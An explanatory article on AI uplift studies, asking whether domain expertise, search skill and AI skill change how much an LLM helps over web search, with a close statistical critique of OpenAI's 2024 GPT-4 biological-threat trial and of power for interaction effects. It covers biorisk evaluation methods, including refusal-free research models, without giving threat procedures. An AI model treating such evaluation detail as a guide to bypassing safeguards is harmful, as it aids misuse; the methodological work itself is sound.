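# Do search skill and domain expertise change how much AI helps over internet search?

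## How skill could change the benefit of AI over internet search

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes people's performance on a task. Most recent uplift studies test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Biology is one of the main fields, because governments and AI developers want to know whether LLMs let untrained people do work, including dangerous work, that used to require a specialist. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six dealt with biology or biological risk. The samples ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

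Some trials recruit only novices, while others recruit a mixture. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), for example, included both biology experts and students. If an LLM helps one of these groups much more than the other, a trial's estimate of how much AI helps depends on whom the researchers recruited.

### The basic trial

Researchers recruit participants and let chance, in practice a random number generator, decide who goes into which of two groups. One group, the internet-only control arm, may use search engines and ordinary websites but no AI model. The other, the AI arm, gets the same internet access plus an LLM. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results on the same scale, ideally without knowing which arm an answer came from. The uplift is the difference between the two averages:

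uplift = mean score in the AI arm − mean score in the internet-only control arm

If the control arm averages 4 points out of 10 and the AI arm 5.5, the uplift is 1.5 points. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute the 1.5 points to the AI. Fast readers, keen volunteers and people who slept badly are equally likely to land in either arm, so with enough participants the arms start out alike on average, and AI access is the only systematic difference between them. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because the figure can be zero or negative.

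Both arms have internet access because the trial is meant to measure what AI adds to the resources people already have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies from 2023 to 2026, and the same comparison of AI plus web against web alone recurs among them. Keeping AI out of the control arm is difficult because search engines now build it into their results and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological AI evaluations, lists both problems among the weak points of the design. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tried to avoid them by limiting controls to "2023 level online resources". Control participants who use AI receive part of the treatment, which makes the measured uplift too small. If novices rely on AI summaries in search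 results more than experts do, this would also distort the comparison between the two groups.

The claim that experts gain more than novices from AI can only be supported by measuring the uplift in each group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an attempt to run volunteers through a test protocol, and concludes that statistical power and hypothesis testing make no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe how AI changes people's behaviour. That is a reasonable position for an early pilot, but not for a study comparing experts with novices.

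### Domain expertise, search skill and AI skill

Domain expertise is knowledge of a subject and practice in it, such as a biologist gains from a doctorate and years of laboratory work. Search skill is the ability to find, judge and combine information on the web, whatever the subject. AI skill is the ability to get good answers from an LLM and to spot its errors. A person can have one of these without the others. A reference librarian may be able to find a sound source on nearly any subject but know little biology. A senior biologist may know the papers in her field well but search badly outside it and never have used a chat assistant, while her first-year student has used one daily for years.

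Methodologists have begun to separate at least two of the three. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers measure domain expertise and "AI literacy" separately, before assigning participants to arms. One practitioner from an AI company, interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed at the same question after six months of practice, though their knowledge of biology would not have changed.

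*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) also provides direct evidence that working well alone and working well with an LLM are different abilities. It analysed data on 667 people using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with the AI, but not on their own. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports the statistical evidence for two abilities as a difference of 50.9 (standard error 10.2) in expected log predictive density, which measures how well a statistical model predicts data it has not seen. Riedl and Weidmann's study did not measure search skill separately, so it does not show how search skill relates to either ability.

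Domain expertise and AI skill are distinct but can be related. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals at one technology company and found a correlation of 0.51 between self-rated expertise in data science and willingness to trust and delegate to AI. Part of that correlation may come from the questionnaire, because the expertise score counts how often a person already does data science with AI help. A trial that measures domain expertise with a score like this will also pick up some AI skill.

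### What an LLM takes over from a search

Suppose a homeowner finds white powder on a cellar wall and wants to know whether it matters. A builder has the advantage of knowing to search for "efflorescence", the word for salts that water leaves behind on masonry. The homeowner uses search skill to make up for her missing domain expertise: she searches for "white powder on brick", learns the word from the second page she opens, and searches again. Then she picks sources from results that mix building guidance with firms selling damp treatments. She reads them and combines what they say, since one page explains the salts, another explains ventilation, and neither is about a cellar like hers. Finally she checks the conclusion, perhaps by taping a plastic sheet to the wall and seeing on which side the moisture collects.

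An LLM does almost all of the first of these jobs, since it can turn "white powder on brick" into the technical term without a second search. It also chooses the sources, which saves the homeowner work, but she may never see which web pages or imperfectly recalled training texts the answer draws on. It condenses the reading to whatever level she asks for. It also combines the information if she mentions the facts that matter, such as the age of the house, but someone who doesn't know which facts matter may leave them out.

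Users still have to check an LLM's answers, and checking is harder than with search because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, found that novices often gave the assistant the exam question nearly word for word, against instructions. Experts mainly used it to check answers they already had, and they were more likely to recognise its fabrications and ignore them. Because novices copied the questions, their requests were longer, contained more jargon and looked more expert to the judges than the experts' requests did.

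Ma and colleagues built this sort of error into their task. They gave everyone the same AI coding agent and 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left. Given a single request, the agent would make up a substitute for the missing record from the same variables it then used for prediction, so the accuracy it reported, about 0.90, was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this flaw. Two experts noticed it in their own work, but no novice did.

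### Why novices might gain more, and why experts might

In a hypothetical task marked out of 10, the LLM alone would score 5, while with only the internet, novices would score 3 and experts 6. If participants given the LLM all submit its answer unchanged, they all score 5, so novices gain 2 points and experts lose 1. If they can recognise the better of two answers, experts keep their own and gain nothing, while novices still gain 2. Either way, the LLM supplies what experts already had, so its advantage over internet search shrinks as expertise grows.

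A good deal of evidence suggests that AI helps people most when it is better at the task than they are. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the stronger of the two working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis, found that AI helped by a wide margin when the AI alone beat the human alone, but not when the human was stronger (p = 0.007). Novices are, almost by definition, the people an LLM is most likely to beat. *The AI Pyramid* (2026) cites a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that AI assistance raised productivity in customer support by 15% on average and by 30% among novices.

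The opposite prediction is that skilled users gain more, because how much an LLM helps depends on how well it is used. Perhaps the model in the example can do much better than 5 for a user who asks precise questions, supplies the relevant details and throws out its mistakes. Then an expert might reach 9, a gain of 3, while a novice who takes the first answer reaches only 5, a gain of 2. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that LLMs working alone often outscored novices who were using them, so those novices were missing good answers the models could give. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that less-skilled workers gained more in several experiments, but also that AI harmed users who could not judge its output. In one study it covers, among people of equal ability, those who best knew when they were likely to be wrong gained the most.

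The disagreement is therefore about whether AI narrows or widens the gap between experts and novices. Experts gain more from AI only if they outscore novices by more in the AI arm than in the control arm. The direction is fairly easy to guess for search skill and AI skill. Search skill raises scores in the control arm but matters less once an LLM finds and combines the material, so good searchers should gain less from AI, except to the extent that they use the web to check the model. AI skill can raise scores only in the AI arm, so people who have it should gain more. Domain expertise raises scores in both arms, so reasonable people disagree about whether experts gain more or less than novices.

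Ma and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that AI narrows skill differences when time is short and widens them when it is not. Most of the studies behind these results compare people who have AI with people who do not, with little detail on whether the second group could search the web. The internet already gives novices some of what experts know, so novices' extra gain from AI may be smaller in a trial whose control group has internet access but no AI.

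### Moderators, interaction effects and the limits of the scale

A moderator is a characteristic that people have before the trial and that changes the size of the uplift. The interaction effect is the difference between the uplift in one group and the uplift in another. Invented scores out of 10 show how it works:

| | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3 | 5 | 2 |
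| Experts | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The interaction effect is (5 − 3) − (7 − 6) = 1 point in the novices' favour. Experts still score higher in both arms; the interaction concerns only how much each group gains. Analysts usually put the same sum into a regression:

score = a + b × AI + c × expert + d × (AI × expert)

"AI" is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for everyone else, and "expert" is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. From the table, a = 3 (novices without AI), b = 2 (the novices' uplift), c = 3 (the experts' lead over novices without AI) and d = −1 (the interaction effect, which is the experts' uplift minus the novices').

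Whether novices or experts benefit more can depend on whether the gain is measured in points or as a ratio. If novices went from 1 to 2 and experts from 6 to 8, experts would gain more points, but novices would double their score while experts improved by a third. Zhang's headline result, that novices with an LLM were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without one, is a ratio, so it can't be compared directly with a difference in points from another trial.

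Floor and ceiling effects, where scores are too low or too high for a trial to show a difference, can produce results that seem to support either prediction. On an easy task, experts might average 9 out of 10 with the internet alone. Their uplift cannot exceed 1 point, so novices who go from 3 to 5 will seem to benefit more. On a very hard task, novices might score 0 in both arms while experts go from 3 to 5. AI will then seem to help experts more, even if it brought novices close to scoring their first point. Pass-or-fail outcomes are especially prone to these effects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) planned its laboratory trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence of tasks. Even on those optimistic figures, most people in both arms would fail and so get the same mark. Some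 of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend scoring the sub-tasks of a long job separately, which gives a trial some chance of detecting partial progress.

### Why researchers cannot randomise expertise

Researchers can randomly assign AI access, but not expertise. In the table above, AI access was randomly assigned within each group, so the uplifts of 2 for novices and 1 for experts are sound estimates of how much AI helped each group. The difference between them is also a sound description of how much more AI helped the novices, but expertise may not be the cause. Experts and novices also differ in age, English reading speed, motivation, trust in machines, and very possibly search skill and AI skill, and any of these might explain the difference.

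A trait can predict how much a treatment helps without being the cause of the difference. Lecture notes from UPC, the technical university in Barcelona, give an example from heart surgery. If an operation helps patients in Greece more than patients in Rome, the reason may be that Greek surgeons are better. The notes call nationality a "surrogate" effect modifier and the quality of surgery the causal one. A biology PhD could likewise be a surrogate, predicting how much AI helps without being the cause. AutoAnalysis found that crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants (p < 0.001). Crowdworkers may differ from everyone else in pay, haste, attention and the tasks they receive, and the finding alone does not show which of these, if any, explains the result.

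Epidemiologists use different terms for the two cases. *On the distinction between interaction and effect modification* (2009) uses "interaction" for the effects of two interventions and "effect modification" where the effect of one intervention varies between groups. By these definitions the table shows effect modification, though the guidelines for AI trials refer to interaction terms in both cases. Bansak (2021), in *Estimating causal moderation effects with randomized treatments and non-randomized moderators*, uses "causal moderation" for the stronger claim that changing the moderator would itself change the effect. He sets out the conditions under which researchers can estimate causal moderation when the treatment was randomized but the moderator was not. In practice, they have to adjust for other differences between the groups, and they can adjust only for those they measured.

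If researchers test search skill after the task, people in the AI arm may have picked up habits from the LLM, so the AI itself may have changed their scores (post-treatment bias). Testing beforehand can prompt people to behave differently in the trial, a problem analysed in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2025). For example, a biologist who has just filled in a form about her qualifications may be slower to accept a chatbot's answer. Blocked randomisation, in which researchers group people by expertise and then randomly assign them to an arm within each group, ensures that both arms have the same share of experts, but experts and novices may still differ in other ways.

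A short course can raise search skill and AI skill, so researchers could randomly assign people to a day's training in web search, then randomly assign access to the LLM. The difference in uplift between trained and untrained people would then reflect the training. Some uplift studies already give participants introductory AI training, according to the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed, but they do this to even out skill, and researchers cannot tell how training changed the uplift if everyone in the trial received it.

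## OpenAI's 2024 trial with biology PhDs and students

OpenAI published its trial in January 2024 as a possible "tripwire", a test to detect when one of its models gives people better access to dangerous biological information than the internet does. The company believed it was the largest human study of that question at the time. OpenAI recruited biologists with PhDs and students with much less training, and randomised each group separately, which gave a separate estimate of uplift for each. The experts' uplift in accuracy was about three and a half times the students'. But the two groups used different versions of the model, so expertise may not explain all of that difference.

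### Participants, tasks and grading

Fifty of the 100 participants were biologists with PhDs and professional wet-lab experience, and the other 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Each of the four groups had 25 people.

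People in the control arm could use search engines, databases, articles and their own knowledge, but were disqualified if they used any generative AI, including the AI summaries in Google's search results. People in the AI arm could use any mix of the same sources and GPT-4, and using GPT-4 was optional. The model had no browsing or data-analysis tools, so participants had to do any web searching themselves. Both arms first took a short course on LLMs, in which they were advised to ask a model to show its work step by step and give evidence, and were warned about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

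Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage OpenAI identifies in creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each participant worked alone and attempted all five in random order, so that practice would not favour any one task. OpenAI had each task cover a different process and a different agent so that nobody could piece the answers together. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that the results generalise and wrongly treats the trial as a test of one threat scenario, though five tasks are still a small sample of what such work involves.

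Participants had up to five hours. Only two of the 100 ran out of time, and the median time was 3.03 hours for experts and 3.16 hours for students, so the limit probably had little effect on the scores.

OpenAI recorded five outcomes. Answers were scored for accuracy, from 1 to 10, based on whether they included all the key steps. They were also scored for completeness, meaning the practical details needed to carry out those steps, and for innovation, meaning new approaches. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and the participant's own rating of how hard the task was. A virologist with over ten years' experience in assessing such threats graded the answers against a rubric without knowing which arm they came from. A second expert confirmed the grades, and an LLM served as a third check.

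The accuracy scale had an unusual rule that gave participants no points for the more advanced steps in a category if they missed a preliminary one. OpenAI reasoned that an early failure would make the later steps useless in practice. As Walsh points out, someone who made an early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. This makes the scores noisy, because a model could add several points by reminding a participant of one forgotten step, or remove as many by giving bad advice on it. The rule may also create a floor effect among weak participants.

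### Scores in the two cohorts

Experts with GPT-4 and the internet scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts with the internet alone. For students, the uplift was 0.25 points. On completeness, the uplift was 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The experts gained more on both measures, but OpenAI tested the uplift within each cohort and did not report a test of the difference between them.

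GPT-4 made little difference to the other outcomes. It did not save time in either cohort, and tasks took roughly 20 to 30 minutes on average. Participants who had it did not find the tasks easier. Innovation scores were low in every group, perhaps because well-known methods were enough and people had no reason to invent new ones.

Part of the completeness uplift may be an artefact of how people write up their answers. LLMs produce long, detailed answers, whereas a person searching the web may find a detail, judge it important and still not write it down. OpenAI raises this possibility and says it could not tell whether the model had helped people know more or only record more. Accuracy is less affected because it depends on the key steps, so it is the better guide to whether experts gained more.

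Accuracy rose on almost all tasks in both cohorts. On two of them, magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 reached the experts' baseline, the average score of experts who had only the internet. This is the trial's best evidence that an LLM can substitute for expertise, but the students' uplift of only 0.25 points limits its strength. If 0.25 is the simple average over five tasks, the students' gains add up to only 1.25 points. Unless GPT-4 lowered their scores a lot on the other three tasks, it can't have raised them much on these two, and the experts' lead there must have been small to begin with. OpenAI also singled out these two results, the most favourable of the five, after seeing the data.

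OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, the level at which it judged an answer starts to cause concern, because the number of people who come close to a full answer matters more for safety than a shift in the average. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it on almost all tasks, but Barnard's exact test, which is suited to small counts, found no significant difference on any task. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. Higher thresholds were uninformative because hardly anyone scored 9 or 10 except on ideation. Across all five tasks combined, experts with GPT-4 had more high scores than those without it, by what the researchers call a moderately large margin, but this difference was not significant either.

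These statements rest on very small counts. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who criticised the trial soon after it appeared, points to the formulation task, on which one of 25 experts reached the threshold of 8 with the internet alone and four of 25 did with GPT-4. He observes that on one reading the model made experts four times as likely to succeed. The two groups differed by only three successes. If GPT-4 had no effect and five of the 50 experts would have reached 8 either way, random assignment would still put at least four of those five in the AI arm about 17% of the time.

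Marcus's better argument is that experts with GPT-4 were ahead on all five tasks at this threshold. Five coins all land tails only once in 32 tries, so he considers the pattern significant even by that crude measure. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If chance had put a few unusually able biologists in the AI arm, they would have raised its count on every task. The pattern is suggestive, but the probability of it arising by chance is higher than one in 32. Marcus also notes that few students reached the threshold in either arm.

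### The correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI summarised the trial as showing "at most a mild uplift" that was not statistically significant. That conclusion depends on how the company adjusted for the number of statistical tests it ran.

For each outcome, task and cohort, the researchers used a one-sided t-test to test whether the AI arm's mean was higher than the control arm's by more than chance would readily produce. Five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual cut-off of p < 0.05 would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests, which would lower it to 0.001 for 50 tests. No difference in the trial passed the corrected cut-off, and the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of means, gave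 the same result.

The correction reduces the trial's power, the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. With 25 people in each arm, an uncorrected one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of about 0.7 standard deviations. At a cut-off of 0.001, the uplift has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The stricter test would detect an effect of 0.64, the average in the meta-analysis described earlier, less than one time in five. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects.

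In a footnote, OpenAI added that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed to correct for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". The main text has just given separate figures for experts and students, and it is unclear whether "this difference" refers to the experts, the students or everyone together. This matters for the question of who gains more, because a significant result for the experts alone would mean something different from a significant average over all 100 participants.

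Marcus argues that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction, which he says is meant for researchers who run many tests with no particular hypothesis and then report whichever comes out significant. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether people with an LLM are more accurate, and needed only one test to answer it. He also criticizes OpenAI for not giving a p-value for the result in the footnote, and notes that a non-significant result does not prove there is no effect.

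He is right that the correction was too harsh for the main question. The 50 tests were far from independent because the different outcomes and tasks measured the same people doing related work, and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary for such tests. It is less clear that the single test on total accuracy should replace it. That test would be most convincing if the researchers had chosen accuracy as the primary outcome before seeing any data, but OpenAI's account lists five outcomes without naming one as primary. OpenAI questions its own method for a different reason: significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, but for a tripwire, missing a danger may be much worse than a false alarm.

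Later accounts simplified the result in opposite directions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), reports "no statistically significant uplift" and omits the footnote about total accuracy. It also lists the second cohort as undergraduates, although OpenAI had warned that the cohort was not representative of them. Walsh writes that the results would have been significant without the correction, but the footnote covers only total accuracy. Neither account mentions that the experts' uplift was larger than the students'.

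### Why the two cohorts are not comparable

The experts' 0.88 is a fair estimate of what their version of GPT-4 did for PhD biologists under their conditions, and the students' 0.25 is a fair estimate of what another version did for students under theirs. The cohorts differed in at least these ways apart from their training in biology:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the AI arm | Research-only GPT-4, which answered without refusals | Standard GPT-4, which refused some requests |
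| Conversations containing a refusal | 3 (about 1%) | 30 (about 10%) |
| Supervision | On site, with a proctor in the room and phones confiscated | Live proctored session without the on-site security |
| Use of LLMs outside the trial | Very few used them daily | About half used them daily |

The most serious difference is the model each group used. OpenAI built the research-only version to measure what GPT-4 could do without its safeguards, and for security reasons it let only the vetted experts use it. The versions differed in more than refusals. In a sample of conversations, the research-only model gave longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), cited more sources, some of them invented, and included more statistics. A model that supplies more items will tend to raise completeness scores whoever uses it.

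It is hard to say how much the refusals held the students back. The figures in the table come from a search for typical refusal phrases. When the researchers had GPT-4 classify the records, it flagged 28 student responses and 17 expert ones, a much smaller gap. Both counts include some technical errors, such as dropped connections, that looked much like refusals in the logs. But students who met refusals spent what OpenAI calls a non-trivial amount of time on them, while the experts could spend that time on the task.

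OpenAI cautioned that people using the public version of GPT-4 might not benefit as the experts had with the research-only model. It also gave its use of the research-only model as one possible reason its results differed from those of a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had found no benefit.

The students had more practice with chat assistants, which should have helped them get more out of GPT-4 if AI skill works as one would expect. OpenAI says it made up for the experts' lack of practice partly by giving them the research-only model. That may have been sensible for a study of worst-case risk, but it makes the experts and students harder to compare, because neither the effect of practice nor the effect of the different model was measured.

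Supervision could matter too. An in-person proctor watched the experts' screens to make sure nobody in the control arm used AI. Students in the control arm could have broken this rule more easily, and if any did, the students' measured uplift would have been smaller. OpenAI gives no indication that this happened.

The students, whose median age was 25, were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or from comparing them with the experts. If the two groups were closer in expertise than planned, any effect of expertise on uplift would appear smaller than it would in a comparison of PhDs with true novices.

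These factors affect the result in different directions, and nobody knows how large any of them is. An extra group of 25 experts with the standard GPT-4 would have helped a lot in separating them. If that group had gained only 0.25 points, the research-only model could account for the whole difference, but if it had gained 0.88, the difference would have to come from the people or the setting. A group of students with the research-only model would have been equally useful, but OpenAI did not want students to have it.

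OpenAI later ran a version of the trial that removed this problem. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its safety report on a later model, the company randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o that answered without refusals. The questions again covered all five stages, and Gryphon Scientific again helped write them. Because the trial tested both models with experts and with novices, researchers can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the cohort. However, OpenAI published the pass rates only in a chart and did not compare experts with novices in writing. It also did not say whether people with GPT-4o could use the web as well. If they could not, these groups would not match the AI arm of the first trial, and the result would mix what the model adds with what people lose without search.

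### What the logs recorded about search and AI use

The researchers saved participants' messages to the model and tracked the websites they visited. In both cohorts, people with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question than people without it, so the model replaced some of their searching. Students appeared to send the model more messages than experts, which fits their heavier daily use. In the small sample of conversations the researchers read closely, experts asked more detailed questions.

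These counts measure activity, not search skill. A person may open few pages because the second one had the answer or because they gave up. The trial did not test participants' search skill beforehand, so its data can't show whether good searchers gained less from GPT-4 than poor ones. The logs do suggest that internet search alone was a strong baseline. After reading participants' search histories, OpenAI concluded that the information the tasks required was easier to find online than it had expected. An LLM can add less when the material is easier to find by search, for both students and experts.

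Some people in the AI arm never used the model, and others relied on it entirely and visited no websites. According to OpenAI, these people made up a small but significant fraction of both cohorts. OpenAI analyzed everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, so its figures measure the effect of having access to GPT-4. If the model helps those who use it, this effect is smaller than the effect of using it. For example, if one expert in five ignored the model and gained nothing, an average uplift of 0.88 points across all experts would mean an average of 1.1 points among those who used it. A different share of non-users among the students could widen or narrow the gap in uplift between the cohorts, even if both were equally good at using an LLM.

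OpenAI did not exclude participants who had access to the model but didn't use it, reasoning that real users can also choose to ignore an LLM. Excluding them would have given up the protection of random assignment, because participants chose for themselves whether to use the model, and those who didn't may have been the ones who already knew the answers.

The researchers had worried that people with more LLM experience would do better with the model, but they found no relationship between experience and accuracy. This is weak evidence that AI skill makes no difference, because each level of experience contained only a handful of people and the researchers asked how often participants used LLMs, not how well they used them. The frequent users were also mostly students, who had the more restricted model, and this could have hidden any benefit from practice.

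### GPT-4 as a historical case

The trial tested a 2023 model without web access, and later models are far more capable. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested its newer models on long written questions about the same five stages, without human participants. The versions that answer without refusals seemed able to combine information on every stage, as did competing models. An LLM graded the answers, and a model that answers well alone will not necessarily help a person as much, but the results make it likely that newer models would help more than GPT-4 did.

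Newer models have also outperformed experts on some tests. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of questions correctly on a hard test of laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise. AI tends to help people most when it is better at the task than they are, so the larger uplift for experts may not carry over to newer models.

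OpenAI's concern has shifted towards novices. According to *Risky Business*, a biosecurity commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the company classified its later ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology because of the risk that it could meaningfully help novices cause biological harm. ChatGPT Agent could browse websites and carry out multi-step research, which participants using GPT-4 had to do themselves.

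## Testing whether experts and students differ, and what pooled results hide

In OpenAI's trial, the experts' uplift in accuracy was 0.63 points larger than the students'. The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, which could explain the gap. Chance could also explain it, because a trial with only 25 people in each group can easily produce a gap that large when there is no real difference. OpenAI did not report a statistical test of the gap.

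### How uncertain the gap is

The missing test would use the regression from the first section:

score = a + b × AI + c × expert + d × (AI × expert)

For OpenAI's trial, b is the students' uplift, 0.25, and the interaction effect, d, is 0.88 − 0.25 = 0.63. The group averages needed to calculate a and c appear only in a chart, but d does not depend on them.

Whether 0.63 is large depends on its standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate from a trial of this size typically falls from the truth. The standard error depends on how much individual scores vary. OpenAI's text gives no standard deviation, so suppose it is 2 points in every group. The average of 25 people then has a standard error of 2/√25 = 0.4. An uplift is the difference between two such averages, and the squares of independent standard errors add, so its standard error is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. The interaction effect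 involves all four averages, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.4²) = 0.80. The pooled effect compares 50 people with 50, so its standard error is 0.40.

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' uplift | 0.25 | 0.57 | −0.86 to 1.36 |
| Experts' uplift | 0.88 | 0.57 | −0.23 to 1.99 |
| Pooled effect | 0.57 | 0.40 | −0.22 to 1.35 |
| Interaction effect | 0.63 | 0.80 | −0.94 to 2.20 |

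The gap is less than one standard error. If GPT-4 had helped both cohorts equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 43% of the time. The interval runs from students gaining 0.94 points more than experts to experts gaining 2.20 points more than students.

The assumed standard deviation of 2 is probably a little high. According to OpenAI's footnote, the difference in total accuracy would be significant without the correction for multiple comparisons. If the company tested one total per person and the claim covers all 100 participants, the standard deviation cannot have been much above 1.7. If the claim covers only the experts, the limit is about 1.9. At 1.7, the gap of 0.63 is still smaller than the standard error of 0.68. The gap becomes significant at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation is below about 0.8, which is hard to believe for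 a ten-point scale on which missing one step can lose several points. Anyone with the individual scores could run the test in a few minutes, and OpenAI's page has a heading for data downloads, but nobody seems to have published the result.

If the true gap is 0.63, a trial of this size would find a significant difference about 12% of the time. To reach the usual target of 80%, researchers would need about 316 people in each of the four groups, or 1,264 in all. At a standard deviation of 1.7, they would need about 230 per group.

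OpenAI had reasons not to recruit on that scale. It says it wanted to expose as few people as possible to sensitive material. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, so 632 experts working three hours each would cost about $190,000, before the cost of vetting, training and supervising them. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, only three had more than 1,000 participants.

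### Why an interaction needs so many more people

Andrew Gelman (2018), a statistician at Columbia University, gives a general version of this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Take a trial with N people, half of them in each arm, and half of each arm from each of two groups, such as experts and novices. Call the standard deviation of the scores σ. The main effect, which for an uplift trial is the pooled effect, compares N/2 people with N/2 people:

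standard error = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction effect uses four averages of N/4 people each:

standard error = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times the sample. If the interaction is only half as large as the main effect, its standard error must be halved again, which takes sixteen times the sample in total.

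Gelman also considers a trial designed to have 80% power for its main effect, which must then be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An interaction half that size, with twice the standard error, is 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the trial has a 10% chance of detecting it. Only large estimates reach significance, so the significant ones are on average more than three times the true effect. In OpenAI's trial, with a standard deviation of 2, a gap would have had to exceed about 1.6 points to be significant, which is two and a half times the gap it observed.

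The factor of sixteen depends on the assumption that an interaction is half as large as the main effect. When several readers of his post asked why it should be, Gelman answered that this is a starting point which researchers should change to suit their case. Gelman (2023) gives three examples with the same average effect of 20. If the effects in the two groups are 15 and 25, the interaction is 10 and detecting it takes sixteen times the sample needed for the main effect. If they are 10 and 30, it takes four times the sample. If they are 0 and 40, the interaction is twice the main effect and takes the same sample.

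OpenAI's estimates fall between the last two of these, since the gap (0.63) is slightly larger than the pooled effect (0.57). Taken at face value, they imply that a trial would need about 98 people in each group to detect the pooled effect and 316 to detect the gap. But the gap could easily be noise, so planning a trial around it would be unwise. If the true gap were half the pooled effect, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or more than 6,000 in all, which is more than any of the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed had.

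According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, researchers who have found an effect in one group need four times as many people per cell to show that it is 70% smaller in another. A two-cell study of 100 people would become a four-cell study of 800. OpenAI's study is a similar case because its students gained about 70% less than its experts, but its 25 people per cell were probably too few to establish even the experts' uplift.

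These calculations also assume that researchers know exactly who is an expert and who used the AI. A commenter on Gelman's 2023 post argues that the figure of sixteen is too optimistic because researchers usually don't know either exactly. If one person in five in each group is misclassified, so that some "students" know as much as the experts and some "experts" as little as the students, the measured gap shrinks to 60% of the real one and the sample needed to detect it nearly triples. Misclassification may well have affected OpenAI's study, where the student cohort was more educated than planned and some people with access to GPT-4 never used it.

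### Significant in one group but not in the other

Instead of running an interaction test, researchers often test the uplift separately among experts and novices. When it is significant among experts but not among novices, they conclude that AI helps experts more. Gelman (2005) objected that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one is often not itself significant, a point he developed with Hal Stern in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

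The problem also arises when p-values are far from the cut-off. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. The first estimate is 2.8 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.3, so they are about 1.5 standard errors apart. The difference between two independent estimates with the same standard error has a standard error 1.4 times as large, so this difference is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero. A difference of that size is ordinary between two trials of the same thing.

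OpenAI's trial could easily have found a significant uplift for experts but not for students. With a standard deviation of 1.8, a single one-sided test on total accuracy would give that result, with the students' uplift far from significant, even though the two uplifts would differ by less than one standard error.

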